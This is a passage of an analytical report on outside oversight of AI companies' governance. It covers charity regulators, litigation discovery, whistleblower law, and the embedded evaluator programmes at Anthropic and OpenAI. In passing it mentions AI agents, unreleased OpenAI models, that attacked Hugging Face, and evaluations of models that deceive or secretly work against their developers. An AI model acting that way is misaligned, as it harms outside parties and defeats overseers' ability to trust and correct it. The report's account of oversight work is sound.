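| Anthropic | The rules that bind its trustees | Non-disclosure | Outside shareholders | A securities filing | About three years |
| xAI | It had given up benefit corporation status | Non-disclosure, although the document was on file | Nobody had the task | A journalist's use of state records | 15 months |

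Complexity is not the main cause in any row of the table, though it added to the confusion about OpenAI's caps. The table probably makes complex structures look better than they are, because it can include only facts that came out. Somebody always knows about a secret contract, and that person may leak it or have to produce it in court. But if six documents together weaken a constraint, there may be nobody who knows.

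In two cases, CareFirst and St. David's, public officials uncovered the hidden fact themselves. They could insist on seeing the organisation's papers because they could refuse something it badly wanted, which was approval of a sale for CareFirst and a tax exemption for St. David's. Most of the other facts came out because a company wanted to sell shares, or through a lawsuit or a journalist.

### State charity offices

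Where a mission lock rests on charitable assets, the attorney general is usually the main outside overseer, but few states employ many people for this work. Lott, Boris and colleagues surveyed the state offices that regulate charities for *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016). They counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in the 48 jurisdictions, including some US territories, that gave figures. Fifteen jurisdictions had less than one full-time post, another ten had fewer than three, and only nine had ten or more.

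The figures are about 12 years old. The survey dates from 2013 and 2014, and later analyses by the Urban Institute, a research organisation that took part in the survey, reuse the same answers. Because the offices were promised anonymity, the study does not show how many of these people worked in California or Delaware.

These offices spend much of their time on other matters. Fundraising abuse was the most common area of enforcement, named by 62% of offices, while 36% named governance. Charities most often had to notify the attorney general of mergers, closures and sales of assets. Raising the cap on investors' profits in a subsidiary, as OpenAI did, is none of these, so it would not have triggered such a notice.

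Offices can hire help for a very large case, as Delaware did when it reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, but someone first has to notice that there is a case. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether anyone did. Lott and colleagues found that nearly all offices used letters and informal settlements, and that even other agencies in the same state may not know about an enforcement action. An attorney general could have asked OpenAI about the cap in 2023 and received a satisfactory answer without the public hearing of it.

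### Courts, securities filings and requests for records

Discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before a trial, can uncover more than any other route. It revealed Greg Brockman's private notes and Microsoft's profit limits, which no filing rule would have covered. It is also expensive. Elon Musk could pay for a long case, but a small donor with the same suspicions would probably have given up. Discovery is limited to evidence relevant to the claims in the case, and judges often let companies keep what they hand over confidential unless someone uses it in court. A settlement may leave most of it private.

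A cheaper option for shareholders of a Delaware company is to ask to inspect its books. In 2025 Delaware narrowed this right, largely to formal records such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. Shareholders can therefore learn what managers told the directors more easily than what they left out. Such omissions were the problem at CareFirst and, according to Toner, at OpenAI.

Securities filings are free to read and disclose contracts that a company would rather keep private. But the filing rules are meant for people deciding whether to buy shares, so they cover who can elect directors and what the company owes a major supplier, and little about why a board released a particular model. The company also chooses when to start filing. WellPoint published its details in 1992 and Anthropic in 2026 because each wanted to raise money from the public.

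A journalist can get a document by request only if someone has already given it to a government office or the law obliges the organisation to share it. Company charters, charities' tax returns and their applications for tax exemption are available, but a journalist has no right to see a subsidiary's contract with an investor. Public-records laws let people request papers that a state has collected from a company, but they usually exempt trade secrets, and California's also has an exception for the attorney general's investigations. The state could therefore hold the contract that defines the powers of OpenAI's safety committee, and a journalist might still be unable to get it.

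### Employees who report problems

Employees can know things that none of these routes would uncover, such as a warning that a manager ignored, but they also have the most to lose by disclosing them. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

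A week later, the fired researchers sent an open letter to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, quotes their worry that the company's statements about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that the researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's internal investigation, but other employees may become more cautious either way.

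Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and pass what it receives to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help with the problem Toner described.

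The law would not cover a finance employee who noticed that a profit cap was rising, because a profit cap is not a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to an agency or a superior, and the SEC can reward people whose reports lead to large penalties. But a workaround to a mission lock is lawful by definition, so an employee who reports one may find that there was no breach to report and that these laws offer little protection. Neither California law lists private safety organisations or journalists among those an employee can safely report to.

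### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In principle, these evaluators could do work that regulators lack the staff for and that employees may be afraid to do.

Anthropic began hosting independent evaluators in October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant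 to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

On November 5, METR published its first large test of this arrangement, an examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say which findings depended on the missing evidence. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

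The access was still useful. METR also checked part of the risk report Anthropic published in August, using a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had much less basis for disputing the company's judgement.

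Public bodies do not automatically get the same access. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of speeding up other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR has seen the evidence but cannot make Anthropic act on it. The committee can question companies in public and press for new laws, but it has to rely on METR's account of the evidence.

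### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations' terms differ, and critics think those terms fall well short of what Sam Altman had promised.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can say publicly if they affected its conclusions. Transluce will also list what it asked for and what OpenAI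 refused. However, it cannot publish results about internal-only models. This restriction matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were models that OpenAI had not released.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, has a team of six for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists internal use of models among its four subjects, so the pilot may cover some of what Transluce cannot. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

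Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that managers dropped a safety test to meet a deadline. The evaluator could look for records of the cancelled test and publish what they show. If there are no records and OpenAI won't confirm the story, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of a published report, but it is least useful when the only evidence is someone's memory.

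The engineer might also hesitate to talk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee OpenAI has not already approved contacts Apollo, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four were really allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restriction on conversations looks more serious after the dismissals in October, whatever the reason for them.

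METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so it resembles a contractor more than an overseer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company broke a promise.

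OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Payment can add to that pressure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

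### Whether the evaluators look at governance

The evaluators' published tasks concern models and safeguards. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. No published task is to check who can remove a director, whether the directors have conflicts of interest, or how much profit reaches the nonprofit. An evaluator working under these terms at OpenAI in 2022 could have tested ChatGPT thoroughly without learning that the board did not know about its release.

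Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broader role, in which evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how the company builds and deploys models, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator might therefore see a manager overrule a safety team and notice that nobody told the board, which would be a finding about governance even though the evaluator had not been asked to read the trust agreement. The announcement also acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

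One of the terms at OpenAI could improve governance directly. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and can take concerns straight to it. For at least six weeks, the committee will have a source of information that managers do not edit. The committee may not act on what it reads, and the public may not find out whether it does.

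The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would make access less dependent on an invitation. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The draft is mainly about dangerous models, so the evaluators might have no reason to look at share classes unless the final law requires it.

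### Studies of complexity and transparency

Complexity is hard to separate from secrecy in the cases alone, because the companies with complicated structures also kept many of their contracts private. A stock market study by the economists Lauren Cohen and Dong Lou, *Complicated Firms* (2012), separates the two better. It used news that affected a whole industry, and compared companies that worked only in that industry with conglomerates that had several lines of business. The news was equally public for both, but it takes more work to calculate what it means for a conglomerate.

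Share prices of the simple companies adjusted before those of the conglomerates. An investor who traded on this delay would have earned about 1.18% a month, and the effect was stronger for more complicated companies. Professional analysts were slow too. Their new forecasts for simple companies predicted the changes they would later make for complicated ones. Complexity delayed understanding even though nobody was hiding the news and many people stood to profit from it. Overseers of a mission rarely have that incentive, so their delay could well be longer.

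Balakrishnan, Blouin and Guay studied a different source of complexity, tax planning, in *Tax Aggressiveness and Corporate Transparency* (2019). They found that companies that work hard to reduce their taxes, which often makes their finances more complicated, were less transparent to investors, although their managers tried to compensate by disclosing more about taxes. This is a correlation, and companies that like aggressive tax planning may also like secrecy. Neither study measures complexity mainly by the number of legal entities, and both cover companies with shareholders, so they are only indirect evidence about a nonprofit with a chain of subsidiaries.

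### More overseers, more chances to notice

Complexity may also help oversight. When several bodies have separate powers, one may notice a problem that another misses, as happened at CareFirst and St. David's.

The survey of charity regulators offers some statistical support. In about 60% of the jurisdictions, the attorney general shares oversight of charities with another office, often the secretary of state's. *Regulation of the Charitable Sector*, a later paper based on the same survey, found that jurisdictions with shared oversight tended to have more kinds of enforcement and outreach, and more staff. Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* adjusted for the number of charities in each state and found that states with shared oversight still had more staff on average. However, the data do not measure the amount or strength of enforcement. States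 that care more about charities might both create a second office and hire more people, so the second office may not be the cause of these differences.

The argument also depends on whether the added bodies are independent. Two attorneys general can each demand documents from OpenAI and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI's older structure had at least seven companies below the nonprofit, but they did not provide seven independent reviewers. Adding an entity run by the same managers, or a board with the same directors, gives overseers more to review without adding another overseer.

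Even independent overseers can leave the checking to one another. In Kansas City, three bodies had some reason to check HCA's spending, but all the deadlines passed before any of them sued.
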